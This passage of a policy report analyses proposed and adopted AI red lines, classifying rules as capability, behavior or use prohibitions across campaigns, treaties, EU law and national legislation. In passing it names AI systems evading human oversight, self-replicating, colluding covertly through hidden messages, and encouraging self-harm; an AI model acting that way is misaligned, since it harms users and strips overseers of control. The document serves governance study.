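- lethal autonomous weapons and military escalation
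- human rights and justice

(An annex has eight rows, because it lists children's safety separately.)

The red lines are sorted this way because the organizers asked participants to identify risks that nobody should ever permit, and then to explore red lines that would prevent them. Each domain is therefore a kind of harm and includes any rule that might prevent it, whether the rule concerns a system's abilities, its behavior or the people using it.

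The manipulation domain includes both behavior and capability prohibitions. One of its red lines forbids AI systems from encouraging self-harm or harm to others, which is a behavior prohibition. Another would ban the deployment of systems with "superhuman persuasion" abilities, which is a capability prohibition. A chatbot with ordinary persuasive ability that talks a teenager into hurting himself crosses only the first line, while a deployed system with superhuman persuasion abilities that has never encouraged harm crosses only the second. A regulator can therefore learn from the domain what harm to worry about, but not what evidence to look for.

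The human rights domain includes a ban on using AI to monitor people for their political beliefs, which is a use prohibition. It also includes the rule that no AI should "be able to define or decide criminal sanctions". Despite the word "able", this is best read as a use prohibition too, because any chatbot can already propose five years in prison for a burglary but can't decide the sentence unless a court gives it the authority. A third entry would give people a right to contest decisions that AI has influenced. Like the assessments in the FAQ's children's example, it places a duty on the people in charge and doesn't prohibit anything outright.

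Sorting by domain can also split up a single hazard, as with steganography, which appears in three of the seven domains. The ban on deploying models capable of it is under offensive cyber capabilities, and the mixed item on covert collusion is under loss of control. A third line, under critical infrastructure, would prohibit the capability only in models that operators are considering for infrastructure. Suppose a company deploys a homework tutor that could hide messages but never does. The model crosses the cyber line but not the infrastructure line, and it crosses the loss-of-control line only if the ability alone counts as a breach.

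The report and the campaign's FAQ often forbid different things even when they address the same hazard, although The Future Society worked on both.

| Hazard | The Future Society's report | Campaign's FAQ, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch | Capability: a system able to trigger a launch | Use: delegating launch authority |
| Superhuman persuasion | Capability: a system with the ability | Mixed: ability plus use for mass manipulation |
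| Child sexual abuse material | Capability: a deployed system able to generate it | Mixed: use or behavior |
| Help with CBRN weapons or other weapons of mass destruction | Behavior: giving answers that can assist | Mixed: capability or behavior |

If an air force connects an AI system to its nuclear launch controls but orders it only to advise, the system breaches the report's line because it could trigger a launch. The air force has not delegated any authority, however, so it does not breach the campaign's line.

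The FAQ's example about children seems to draw directly on the report. Both include child-rights assessments before deployment and monitoring afterward, and both justify the monitoring by describing harms to children as "cumulative". The report lists these measures as recommendations, separate from its red lines, while the FAQ makes them part of the red line. The FAQ also drops the report's capability prohibition on child sexual abuse material. An image generator that could produce such material, even if it never has, would therefore cross the report's red line but not the FAQ's.

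## What governments and companies have committed to

The scientists' statement and the campaign's examples are proposals, but governments and companies have also made commitments. Most of the commitments that include prohibitions forbid particular uses of AI. Two texts agreed in Seoul in 2024 are based on levels of risk or capability instead. The international texts of 2026 call for testing, disclosure and reporting, and contain hardly any prohibitions.

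| Text | Date | Legal force | What it forbids | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | November 2021 | Non-binding | Social scoring, mass surveillance | Use |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (companies, Seoul) | May 2024 | Voluntary | Models whose risks stay above the company's own threshold | Risk threshold, often based on capability |
| Seoul ministerial statement | May 2024 | Non-binding | Nothing | Description of dangerous capabilities |
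| EU AI Act, Article 5 | 2024, in application since February 2025 | Binding, with fines | Eight practices in the original text | Mainly use |
| US–China statement on nuclear weapons | November 2024 | Political | Handing the decision to use them to AI, by implication | Use |
| A Coruña declaration on military AI | February 2026 | Non-binding | Nothing among its reported principles | Duties of oversight |
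| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | September 2026 | Non-binding | Nothing | Testing, with thresholds for convening governments |
| Paris declaration | November 2026 | Political, no sanctions | Nothing | Testing, disclosure, shutdown and reporting |

### Bans on particular uses

UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation in November 2021. It prohibits two uses of AI, stating that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". *The AI Red Line Challenge* (Randolph and Rotenberg, 2024) traces this prohibition to a 2019 appeal by Michelle Bachelet, then the UN's human rights chief, who had instead urged a ban on a class of systems, those that fail to comply with human rights norms. The Recommendation is not legally binding, so a government that builds an AI mass surveillance network goes against it without breaking a legal obligation.

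Article 5 of the EU AI Act is binding law and contains the Act's outright bans. These include social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and predictive policing based solely on profiling. A company that violates the article risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

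Most of these are use prohibitions, but for seven of the eight original practices, the article also forbids placing a system on the market or putting it into service. A company that sells schools a camera system for reading pupils' emotions during lessons violates the ban even before any school switches the system on. If it sells the same software to a film studio for measuring how test audiences react, this ban doesn't apply, although the software has the same ability. For the eighth practice, live biometric identification by police in public places, the article restricts only use and makes exceptions, such as searching for a missing person.

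The article's ban on manipulation combines a system's behavior with the outcome of that behavior. It covers systems that deploy manipulative techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting people's behavior in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. A gambling app that learned to exploit its players' losing streaks might therefore put its maker in breach even if the maker never told it to do so.

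In the statement on nuclear weapons from their November 2024 meeting in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This implicitly prohibits a use of AI, since a government could hardly maintain human control while giving the decision to an AI system. A breach depends on what the government hands over, not on what the system can do. The statement is narrower than the campaign's example on nuclear command, which also covers other critical command decisions. If an AI system tells a president that missiles are on their way and he has six minutes to respond, the decision formally remains his, even if he can do little to check the warning.

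### Broader wording from the G7 and the UN

Some government texts are less specific about what they forbid. In 2023 guidance from its Hiroshima process, quoted by Randolph and Rotenberg, the G7 told organizations not to develop or deploy advanced AI systems in ways that undermine democratic values, harm individuals or communities, "facilitate terrorism, enable criminal misuse, or pose substantial risks".

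This sentence contains nearly every kind of prohibition. Harm to a community is an outcome. Facilitating terrorism could be something a system does or something it is able to do, as with the weapons items in the Beijing statement and the campaign's FAQ. A system can pose a substantial risk without having acted or caused harm. Every part of the sentence restricts organizations, because the restricted acts are development and deployment, but it provides no single test for whether they have complied.

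A UN General Assembly resolution of March 2024 calls on states to cease using AI systems that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law". The resolution restricts use, but whether a use breaches it depends on a property of the system. This makes the restriction closer to a capability prohibition than its wording suggests, because it covers every use of a system that nobody can operate lawfully, including harmless uses.

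According to Schwab and colleagues, the only binding international treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. On prohibitions, it only calls for its parties to consider whether they need moratoriums or bans on systems incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

### The Seoul thresholds

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Others joined later. Each company promised to define thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

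That last promise is a real but conditional prohibition. A company may build a model with a dangerous ability as long as its safeguards bring the remaining risk below the threshold. The commitments also let each company choose whether its thresholds measure capabilities, estimated risk, safeguards or the setting in which the model will run. Two companies with equally capable models that could help a novice make a pathogen could therefore both keep the promise but act differently. One might set its threshold at the ability itself, judge that no safeguard is reliable enough, and stop. The other might set its threshold at the estimated risk after filtering and release its model because the risk is below that threshold.

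Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed on a separate statement the following day. It describes capabilities that could pose severe risks, such as meaningfully helping non-state actors to obtain chemical or biological weapons. It also mentions a "capability or propensity" to evade human oversight, which covers both what a system can do and what it tends to do. The ministers agreed to work on identifying thresholds at which the risks would be severe without mitigation. They did not forbid such systems, and they left open what should happen when a model crosses a threshold.

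### The texts of 2026

The declaration on military AI came out of a summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. According to a Reuters report carried by Asia Financial, its 20 principles affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, encourage clear chains of command, and call for risk assessments, testing and training. These principles set conditions for using military AI but do not prohibit it, although Asia Financial calls the document a declaration against the use of AI in military activities.

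Only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit signed, and the United States and China did not. Around 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed more modest texts at the two earlier summits. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding document. That may partly explain the fall in support, though several people at the summit also blamed tensions between the United States and its European allies.

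In September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. Twenty-two political leaders endorsed it, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia and South Africa, but not those of the United States, China, Britain or France. According to Hindustan Times (2026), the call asks companies for transparent safety protocols, mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. It also asks governments for common standards and a system for sharing reports of serious incidents.

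The Call also asks UN member states to explore a new institution that would bring governments together when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. A system able to carry out a serious cyberattack autonomously would already breach the Beijing statement, but under the Call's proposal it would lead to a meeting where governments could decide to ban the system, restrict it or do nothing. The Call doesn't specify the thresholds, so governments would still have to negotiate what triggers a meeting.

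That month AI executives also signed an accord at the White House. Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) described it as "morally binding". The accord concerns how companies supervise themselves and relies on internal controls and outside auditors.

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* of November 9 (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) contains the year's most detailed commitments. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to support independent evaluation where appropriate. Policymakers, researchers and developers together commit to a common evaluation framework, to publishing their non-sensitive findings, and to sharing warnings about incidents. Signatories also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognize. The declaration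 itself contains no ban, but this promise would cover any ban in a national standard.

In the Paris declaration, the commitment closest to a red line is the developers' promise to have mechanisms to shut down "model operations within their control", including during training and internal use. The campaign's termination example would forbid developing a system that people cannot stop, but the Paris promise covers only what the developer controls. A company that publishes a model's weights therefore has to be able to stop only its own copies. The declaration acknowledges the risk that people will remove safeguards from open models, but it asks signatories only to recognize the importance of addressing it.

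Sources disagree on how many states and companies signed the declaration. The Dutch government lists nine states and nine companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counts six states and ten companies, leaving out Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but adding the Japanese company Sakana AI. The declaration was open to further signatures, which may explain some of the difference. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussion.

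The French safety organization CeSIA, which helps to lead the Global Call for AI Red Lines, complained that the declaration has no means of enforcement. Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk, and Libnanews (2026) adds that the French presidency's communiqué gives no timetable or system of sanctions. Both points are fair. Unless a national safety standard prevented it, a company could publish an evaluation showing that its model gives terrorists substantial help with a chemical weapon, report this to governments, release the model anyway, and still have met most of the declaration's commitments.

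### What national laws prohibit

National and EU rules go further than these declarations. In a working paper of August 2026, Schwab and colleagues counted such rules in twenty jurisdictions they call AI middle powers. These are the European Union and nineteen countries and territories, such as Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. None hosts a developer of the most advanced models, so the United States and China are not in the sample.

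The researchers looked for laws, bills, guidance and national strategies on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks. They included an instrument if it defined such AI, or a subclass such as generative AI, or if it responded to risks specific to it. They found 101 instruments and worked from the original texts, usually making one record for each section. Outside experts then checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

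They found 127 prohibitions and classified each one by whether it targets a use, a capability or an outcome.

| Target | Number | Share of all 127 | In binding law | Name a way to detect a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | 90 | 71% | About half | About half |
| Capability | 24 | 19% | A fifth | Two fifths |
| Outcome | 13 | 10% | No separate figure | No separate figure |

Fifty-six percent of the prohibitions do not specify who would detect a breach. Of the rest, more than half rely on the regulated party to monitor itself, and only 14 percent, or about eight of all 127 prohibitions, identify someone else as the monitor. The strictest rules specify detection less often than average, with 27 of the 39 absolute bans naming no mechanism for it. Many of these bans are in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which depend on complaints, ordinary policing or public pressure to expose violations.

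Schwab and colleagues' scheme has no class for behavior prohibitions, so it has to put them in other classes. They give the example of Emirati ethics instruments under which AI systems must not autonomously hurt or deceive humans, which this report would call a behavior prohibition. The United Arab Emirates accounts for ten of the 24 capability prohibitions, so some of those may be about behavior. If so, the share of rules that target an ability could be even smaller than 19 percent.

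The three totals add up to 127, so each prohibition has a single class. A section that forbids both a use and a capability is therefore never recorded as mixed, and the dataset can't be used to measure how common such sections are. It does show that the types are mixed across jurisdictions. For loss of control, no two of the rules in New South Wales, India and the EU share a threshold or trigger. New South Wales has limits on self-replication and kill switches, India's guidelines require human approval for critical autonomous actions, and under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, developers should not proceed in certain conditions.

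The figures have other limits. The researchers excluded defense and national security, where rules on autonomous weapons and nuclear command would belong, as well as voluntary commitments by companies. A language model helped extract 471 of the dataset's 587 records, which include findings that a rule was absent, and 98 of those 471 came from translated text. A researcher checked every field against the original source. The paper is still a draft, and its authors warn against generalizing from a sample they chose deliberately. A fair number of coding errors probably wouldn't eliminate a difference as large as 90 to 24, but they might make the smaller figures for single countries unreliable.

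### Why legislatures prefer to prohibit uses

Schwab and colleagues say they did not divide their prohibitions into uses and behaviors because legislatures overwhelmingly regulate the conduct of legal persons, so almost every rule would have ended up in one class. They reason that a law has to tell some person what not to do, because a court can fine a company or imprison a person but cannot punish an AI system.

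But this is only part of the explanation, because a capability prohibition can address a person or company too. A law could, for example, forbid companies to release a model that can design a pathogen. Legislatures also usually lack existing law on abilities to build on. Most of the 127 prohibitions concern manipulation, children's safety, or human rights and justice, where the law often already forbids the conduct, specifies whom it binds, and has someone to enforce it. A parliament that has banned child sexual abuse material can extend the offense to synthetic images with a short amendment. To ban an ability, it would also need to choose a test and a passing score, and none of the 127 prohibitions defines a level of capability at which it takes effect. Only one of them covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none covers offensive cyber capability.

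The count might also look different if it included the United States and China. The governments it covers have to regulate models that foreign companies build, and they can more easily reach the people and firms that use those models. All twelve of the United Kingdom's binding provisions in the dataset are in its Online Safety Act and its Crime and Policing Act, and none puts a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model.

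Regulators can enforce some bans on uses before the harm they are meant to prevent. Under Article 5, a regulator can act against a company for selling emotion-reading cameras to schools before any pupils are filmed. The sale is already misconduct, but the harm has not yet happened. The paper's contrast between capabilities and other prohibitions is therefore too strong for uses. According to the paper, a capability can be tested before release, whereas prohibitions on uses and outcomes can be enforced only after misconduct or harm.

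### Is the international debate mainly about capabilities?

Schwab and colleagues contrast this national practice with an international debate that they say focuses largely on capabilities. They write that the Global Call extends to uses but is built around capability categories. The Beijing statement fits their description of the debate well. It contains three capability prohibitions and no pure use prohibition, and it requires developers to show in advance that their systems will stay within the lines.

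It fits the campaign's examples less well. Of the ten in its FAQ in July 2026, six prohibit uses, three of them exclusively, and five are wholly or partly about capability. The government texts focus more on use, as in UNESCO's two bans and the statement on nuclear weapons.

The claim more accurately describes what campaigners want to verify. The Global Call asks for independent evaluation before deployment, which can measure what a model can do but not what customers will later do with it. The debate about testing is therefore mostly about capabilities, even though the lists include many prohibited uses.

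The paper also reports that eight of the EU's Article 5 prohibitions, such as those on facial-image scraping and biometric categorization, fall outside the six areas of risk on which the campaign says its workshops converged. The eight belong to the largest set of binding AI prohibitions in the sample. However, the campaign lists mass surveillance among its examples, so the gap is in its account of the workshops rather than in its position.

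### The end-of-2026 deadline

The Global Call asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. By late November, they had not done so. The September call and the Paris declaration are the closest in subject, but neither sets a red line. On November 24, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

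Governments came closest to negotiating a specific prohibition in the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had separately set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on an agreement. On November 21, after a week of talks, participating countries decided only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). They left open whether the eventual rules would be binding.

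Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons quickly, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026), but the talks require consensus, and the United States, Israel and Russia were opposed. The International Committee of the Red Cross had asked for a ban on using autonomous weapons against people, which is a clear use prohibition. So a red line that is easy to classify can still fail when the states it would bind most oppose it.

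The 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons remains the closest the United States and China have come to a shared red line. Concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for President Trump's meeting with Xi in September 2026, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). After the meeting, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Neither the channel nor the dialogue prohibits anything. The two governments planned another exchange by November, but it's unclear whether that has produced a text.

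## Coalition building as a cause of the mixture

A campaign that needs many signatures can end up with a mixed list even if nobody involved wants one. Suppose an organizer hopes to recruit a children's charity, a privacy group and a laboratory that studies loss of control. The charity wants a line about children. The privacy group wants governments to stop using AI for surveillance, so its line is a use prohibition. The laboratory worries about what a system could do with nobody using it, such as copy itself, so its line is a capability prohibition. If the organizer ranks these concerns or insists on a single kind of rule, one of the groups may leave. Adding a line for each group has almost no downside, so the list grows to include different kinds of prohibition.

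Adding items can explain why a list is mixed, but a single item can also be mixed if organizers leave its wording open so that parties who disagree can all sign. Diplomats call this constructive ambiguity. For example, a line might prohibit deploying "systems that help people build weapons". A company whose model could help but always refuses can sign because it takes the line to be about behavior, while a campaigner who wants that model withdrawn can sign because she takes it to be about capability.

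### What the organizers wrote about their choices

The most direct evidence comes from Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, head of CeSIA and one of the two lead organizers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines. On LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI risk write, a reader told him they were disappointed that the call didn't mention extinction. Segerie replied that the team had hesitated a lot over the word. They decided against centering the message on it because it would have kept most of the heads of state and organizations from signing, and the goal was "the broadest and most influential coalition possible". The call refers instead to a loss of meaningful human control. Segerie considers this a precursor to most of the worst scenarios, including extinction, and early feedback from signatories suggested that policymakers would find it more concrete.

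Segerie gave a similar reason for leaving specific red lines out of the signed text, writing that including one would have been "likely suicidal for the whole project". But he also wrote that even the core team was too unsure how to word the lines, and that he thought some versions would do more harm than good. This second reason doesn't depend on a coalition, since a small group that agreed on everything else could have had the same trouble.

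In another comment, Segerie called red lines a good candidate for a policy to push "in a coalition". Rival states share an interest in preventing the worst cases, many research institutes and advocacy groups already supported the idea, and most AI companies had accepted similar principles in Seoul. He added that the existing red lines were still largely vague. So red lines appealed partly because many parties could support them before anyone had settled what they were.

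These comments explain why the signed text is broad and what it omits, but they don't show that the coalition caused the mixture. "Extinction" refers to a harm, and a rule against it could prohibit a capability, a behavior or a use. The mixture is also in the FAQ, which nobody had to sign. Arthur Grimonpont drafted the FAQ, and three other people revised it. They may well have chosen examples that would appeal to potential signatories, but this is an inference.

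According to the FAQ, red lines are feasible because they are the "lowest common denominator on which states can agree". A list of only what every party accepts would tend to get shorter as more parties joined, but the campaign's list grew. Signatories didn't have to accept any of the examples, so there was little pressure to remove one.

### Matching the examples to the signatories

The signatories have very different concerns. The organizations that signed include children's charities, AI safety institutes, a peace movement from New Zealand and the Chinese developer Z.ai. The campaign's website quotes eight individual signatories, none of whom mentions a specific red line. Maria Ressa warns of "epistemic chaos", engineered pandemics and human rights violations, while Stuart Russell wants to ensure that highly capable AI is not the last event in human history.

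Nearly every example in the Global Call for AI Red Lines' FAQ has obvious supporters among the organizations on its website and the people listed under *Individual Signatories*.

| Example in the FAQ | A signatory with a matching concern | Kind found |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command and control | Sylvia Mishra, director for nuclear policy at the Institute for Security and Technology | Use |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | Peace Movement Aotearoa | Use |
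| Mass surveillance | Joe Cannataci, former UN special rapporteur on privacy | Use |
| Human impersonation | No obvious match | Behavior |
| Children's safety | ChildSafeNet | Mixed |
| Large-scale superhuman persuasion | Nina Jankowicz, a disinformation researcher | Mixed |
| Cyber malicious use | CyberPeace Institute | Mixed |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Ahmet Üzümcü, former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | Mixed |
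| Autonomous self-replication | Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Capability |
| Termination principle | PauseAI | Capability, in a loose sense |

This is weak evidence, because almost any example would match some of the many signatories. A group refusing to sign until the campaign added its line would be stronger evidence. The example about children suggests that groups didn't always need their own line before signing. The initial signatories include two leaders of everyone.AI, a nonprofit concerned with how AI affects children, although the FAQ had no example about children at launch. The list of risks in the signed text mentions the manipulation of children, which may have been enough to attract them.

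For the coalition to explain the mixture of *kinds*, different groups must also want different kinds of prohibition, and there is some evidence that they do. Global Partners Digital is not on the campaign's list of signatories, but its *Drawing the Line* (2026) shows what a human rights organization wants. The paper asks for red lines against biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, predictive policing, and systems designed to manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities. It bases these on human rights law, which it says already binds states and companies, and reserves red lines for harms "inherent to a system's purpose". The first three are naturally use prohibitions because they concern what governments and companies do to people.

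Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute and signed the call, emphasizes the systems themselves. At an event in the week of the launch, he said that certain systems "should not be built or deployed". Communications of the ACM's *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly* describes the red lines he supported as "hard constraints on AI agent capabilities", which are the reporter's words. A coalition with both outlooks could easily produce a list with both kinds of prohibition.

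But the groups match the kinds of prohibition only loosely. Global Partners Digital also wants companies to build safety constraints into their products, and Russell, who shares many of Aguirre's concerns, has argued for red lines on behavior. A difference in outlook also doesn't explain the garbled sentence on children's safety. Constructive ambiguity would explain it only if someone had left the sentence unclear on purpose, and nothing the organizers have written suggests that anyone did.

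### The dispute on LessWrong

The sharpest criticism of the campaign's breadth came from the LessWrong user habryka, in a thread in *Charbel-Raphael's Shortform*, Segerie's collection of short posts. Habryka was glad about the project overall but wrote that "none of these lines seem very red to me", meaning they weren't bright, clear lines.

The first example in the dispute came from UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who had told the Security Council that AI must never lower the barriers to acquiring prohibited weapons. Habryka objected that current systems already give a little help with biological weapons, so the line had been crossed, and asked whether Guterres wanted to ban all AI development immediately. Segerie replied that this red line wasn't the campaign's and agreed that some red lines are useless or even harmful.

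He also pointed to the examples in the FAQ, but a later commenter, apparently habryka again because the comment refers back to the point about weapons, called them generic targets for regulation. The commenter argued that a red line needs an identifiable threshold that triggers drastic action. He gave three deliberately bad red lines in the campaign's style, against AI that threatens many people's jobs, communicates inaccurate things, or takes water from communities with shortages, and asked what distinguished them from the real ones. He predicted confusion and conflict because people "thought they were signing off on drastically different things", and accused the campaign of "tactical conflations".

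The criticism is strongest for the example on weapons of mass destruction. Without the Beijing requirement that the help be substantial, a literal reader could conclude that many deployed systems already cross the line. The criticism is weaker for mass surveillance, where the critic objected that people already use AI for it. A use prohibition can be clear even if people are violating it. The critic treated both examples as thresholds that AI progress might cross, which makes sense for a capability but not for a use.

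The made-up line about jobs is also closer to the campaign than the critic may have intended. The signed text lists mass unemployment among the risks, so a signatory could reasonably have expected a red line about it. The water example is easier to dismiss, because a local water shortage, however serious, isn't the kind of danger the campaign says nobody should ever permit.

Segerie answered that the call was only a first step and that he had just run a workshop to prioritize concrete lines. He accepted that red lines on AI behavior have a "grey area" and that negotiating them could be painful, but argued that a threshold can be useful even if it's arbitrary. In the nuclear and aerospace industries, he wrote, the line is a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe per year, and it could have been set ten times higher or lower. A treaty could state the principle, and a technical body could set the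 thresholds and update them as the science improves.

This is a good answer to the complaint about missing thresholds, but it doesn't address the mixture of types of prohibition. A technical body can choose a number only once it knows what to measure. Suppose a treaty adopted the campaign's cyber example. If the example limits the release of capable agents, the body can choose a test and a score above which developers may not release an agent without controls. If it prohibits attacks, the body must define an attack, and the rule may bind customers as well as developers. Governments would have to choose between these two meanings before the technical work could begin, because the choice determines whom the treaty binds.

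Segerie also replied that the FAQ made it "pretty clear what people are signing on for". That is hard to reconcile with the FAQ's statement that the campaign doesn't focus on endorsing any specific red lines. The critic was right that people could sign the text with very different rules in mind. But neither side produced a signatory who felt misled, and the charge of *tactical* conflation requires intent. Segerie openly defended the breadth of the call, and his doubts about the wording suggest that the organizers hadn't yet settled on a view to conceal.

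He added that 300 media mentions of Nobel laureates calling for global AI regulation were already a good result, even if the policy never came about. For publicity, it doesn't matter much if a nuclear expert and a privacy lawyer have different red lines in mind.

Autonomous weapons, also part of the dispute, are the clearest case of an item that appeals to one part of the potential coalition but not to another. Habryka regretted the focus on them, which he said has "very little to do with catastrophic or existential risk". But Segerie said that Guterres, China and France all told the Security Council they opposed such weapons without human control. An organizer who wants both governments and AI safety researchers to join therefore has a good reason to keep that use prohibition next to a capability prohibition on self-replication.

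### The Beijing statement as a test

The Beijing statement, signed by 24 people, also contains a mixed list, so a broad coalition can't be the only cause of the mixture. But its list has no pure use prohibition and is less mixed than the campaign's, as the coalition explanation would predict.

Yao, Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Ord signed both the Beijing statement and the Global Call, so their reluctance to be specific can't explain why the call names no red lines. The call's wider group of signatories, or its organizers' fear of losing some of them, is a better explanation.

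The Beijing list may also be less mixed because its organizers limited the subject. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for organizers of such meetings, recommends a fairly narrow scope and a spirit of "collaborative truth-seeking" instead of negotiation. It also advises against focusing on military applications, because people often see national security as a contest that one side must lose. Fynn Heide was also the press contact on CHAI's release about the first dialogue. If the Beijing organizers followed the guide's advice, that would explain why their list has no line on autonomous weapons or nuclear command. The campaign's lines on both are use prohibitions, so leaving out military applications also leaves out use prohibitions of this kind.

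Even a meeting of experts involves some compromise. The same guide recommends splitting a deadlocked group into smaller ones, which may find a position that everyone can share. Some of the wording in the Beijing statement could have emerged this way. Haste may also have played a part. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that the scientists' discussions produced the statement by the end of the first day. Haste is less likely to explain the Global Call, which didn't launch until September 2025, although Segerie recalled that some of his team expected to finish it within ten days of the French AI summit that February.

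### The drafting records that would settle it

The most useful record would be Grimonpont's first version of the FAQ. If it already mixed capability, behavior and use prohibitions before anyone outside the team had commented, signatories' demands didn't cause the mixture, although he could still have anticipated them. If it contained mostly capability prohibitions and the organizers added use prohibitions after talking to rights groups and diplomats, the coalition explanation would be much stronger. Letters from people who refused to sign, or who asked for a particular red line, would show whether anyone made their support conditional on an example.

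Earlier drafts of the mixed items could show whether someone loosened a clear sentence to satisfy an objection. For instance, a draft might have banned systems *able to generate* child sexual abuse material until a company asked for a version about use. For the Beijing statement, the equivalent evidence would be any draft the organizers brought to the meeting and the changes participants made that day. Those records may be harder to get, because the 2023 guide advises organizers to keep confidential who said what.

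## Unclear categories and borrowed wording as causes

A list can become mixed without any bargaining. Drafters may confuse what a system can do, what it does and what people use it for, or copy lines from older documents that contained different kinds of rule. Both seem to have happened in the campaign's literature. Copying helps explain why the list has several kinds of item, and loose use of the word "can" explains some of the wrong headings.

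### "Can do" as a definition of behavior

The FAQ of the Global Call for AI Red Lines explains that red lines could focus on AI behaviors, "i.e., what the AI systems can do", or on uses, "i.e., how humans and organizations are allowed to use such systems". But "what the AI systems can do" most naturally describes a capability, not a behavior.

But "can" also expresses permission, as in "you can park here". The FAQ defines uses by what people "are allowed" to do, so "can" may have been meant to refer to what systems are allowed to do, which would be a good definition of a behavior prohibition. The examples that follow don't fit this reading well. They include agents "capable of disrupting critical infrastructure" and systems "capable of replicating", and permission doesn't affect what a system is capable of.

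After the examples, the FAQ presents OpenAI's rule on cyberoffensive capability as a behavioral red line already in operation. It also calls for companies to harmonize their "definitions of critical capabilities".

CeSIA, which helps to lead the campaign, uses the more accurate term "capability red lines" in *AI Red Lines: A Research Agenda*, a post on a forum for AI safety researchers. The post suggests asking forecasters when models might breach these lines. It also proposes harmonizing the companies' own rules, starting with an Anthropic rule and an OpenAI rule about AI that speeds up AI research.

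Anthropic's rule concerns the ability to cause a dramatic acceleration in effective training compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. Anthropic would treat the threshold as reached if it observed or projected two years of average growth in a single year. At an average of about 35-fold a year, two years of growth is roughly a thousandfold (35 × 35).

OpenAI's rule shows how easily an ability can be confused with an act. It covers a model "capable of recursively self-improving" and gives two signs of this ability. The first is that the model is equivalent to a superhuman research scientist. The second is that, for several months, it produces new generations of models in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024. A model that shows the second sign is already carrying out self-improvement, but OpenAI treats that act as proof of the ability.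 People who test models routinely do the same, because an act is usually the best evidence of an ability.

The FAQ's definition therefore probably reflects a missing heading more than ignorance of the difference. It has only two headings, and a rule about what a system can do clearly doesn't belong under uses. Other writers divide the field differently. *The time for AI self-regulation is over* (Pillay, 2025) describes the campaign as seeking limits on "AI behaviours and deployments", and Global Partners Digital (2026) defines red lines as prohibitions on "AI systems and uses", where a ban on a *system* could rest on its abilities, its conduct or its purpose.

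### Surveillance and impersonation under both headings

The OECD blog post *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* lists examples under uses and behaviors, and two subjects appear under both. A subject can reasonably appear under both. For example, a police force breaks a rule on use if it has AI cameras follow everyone who crosses a square, while an AI agent breaks a rule on behavior if it starts watching the neighbors on its own.

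The wording of the surveillance prohibitions is the problem. The line on behaviors requires systems to be "unable to conduct public surveillance", which would rule out many systems that the line on uses allows, since that line restricts only deployment. The post then gives the example of an agent that must never track its neighbors' movements, and adds that the system must withstand jailbreaking. The rule has shifted from what a system can do to what it does, and then to how strong its safeguards are. A household agent that can recognize people on a doorbell camera could probably track a neighbor, so it would fail the requirement as first stated even if it never tracked anyone.

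The two examples on impersonation have a different problem because they forbid different acts. The line on uses forbids directing a system to impersonate someone, while the line on behaviors forbids a system from misleading users by presenting itself as human. A fraudster who has a system clone a finance director's voice and phone the accounts department breaks the line on uses, but he may not cause a breach of the line on behaviors, because he is the user and knows what he is using. A companion chatbot that tells a user it is looking out of its window at the rain breaks only the line on behaviors.

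The post's other behavioral example requires systems to "refuse all requests" for help with biological weapons and never give detailed assistance to "an unauthorised user". As its heading suggests, this prohibits a behavior. A system can refuse only if it receives a request, and the word "unauthorised" could allow a vetted researcher to get an answer, so the system may have the ability to give one.

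### Three senses of "able"

The word "able" can refer to what the underlying model could do, what testers can get it to do with effort, or what the released product will do with its safeguards on. The same model can get a different verdict under each meaning.

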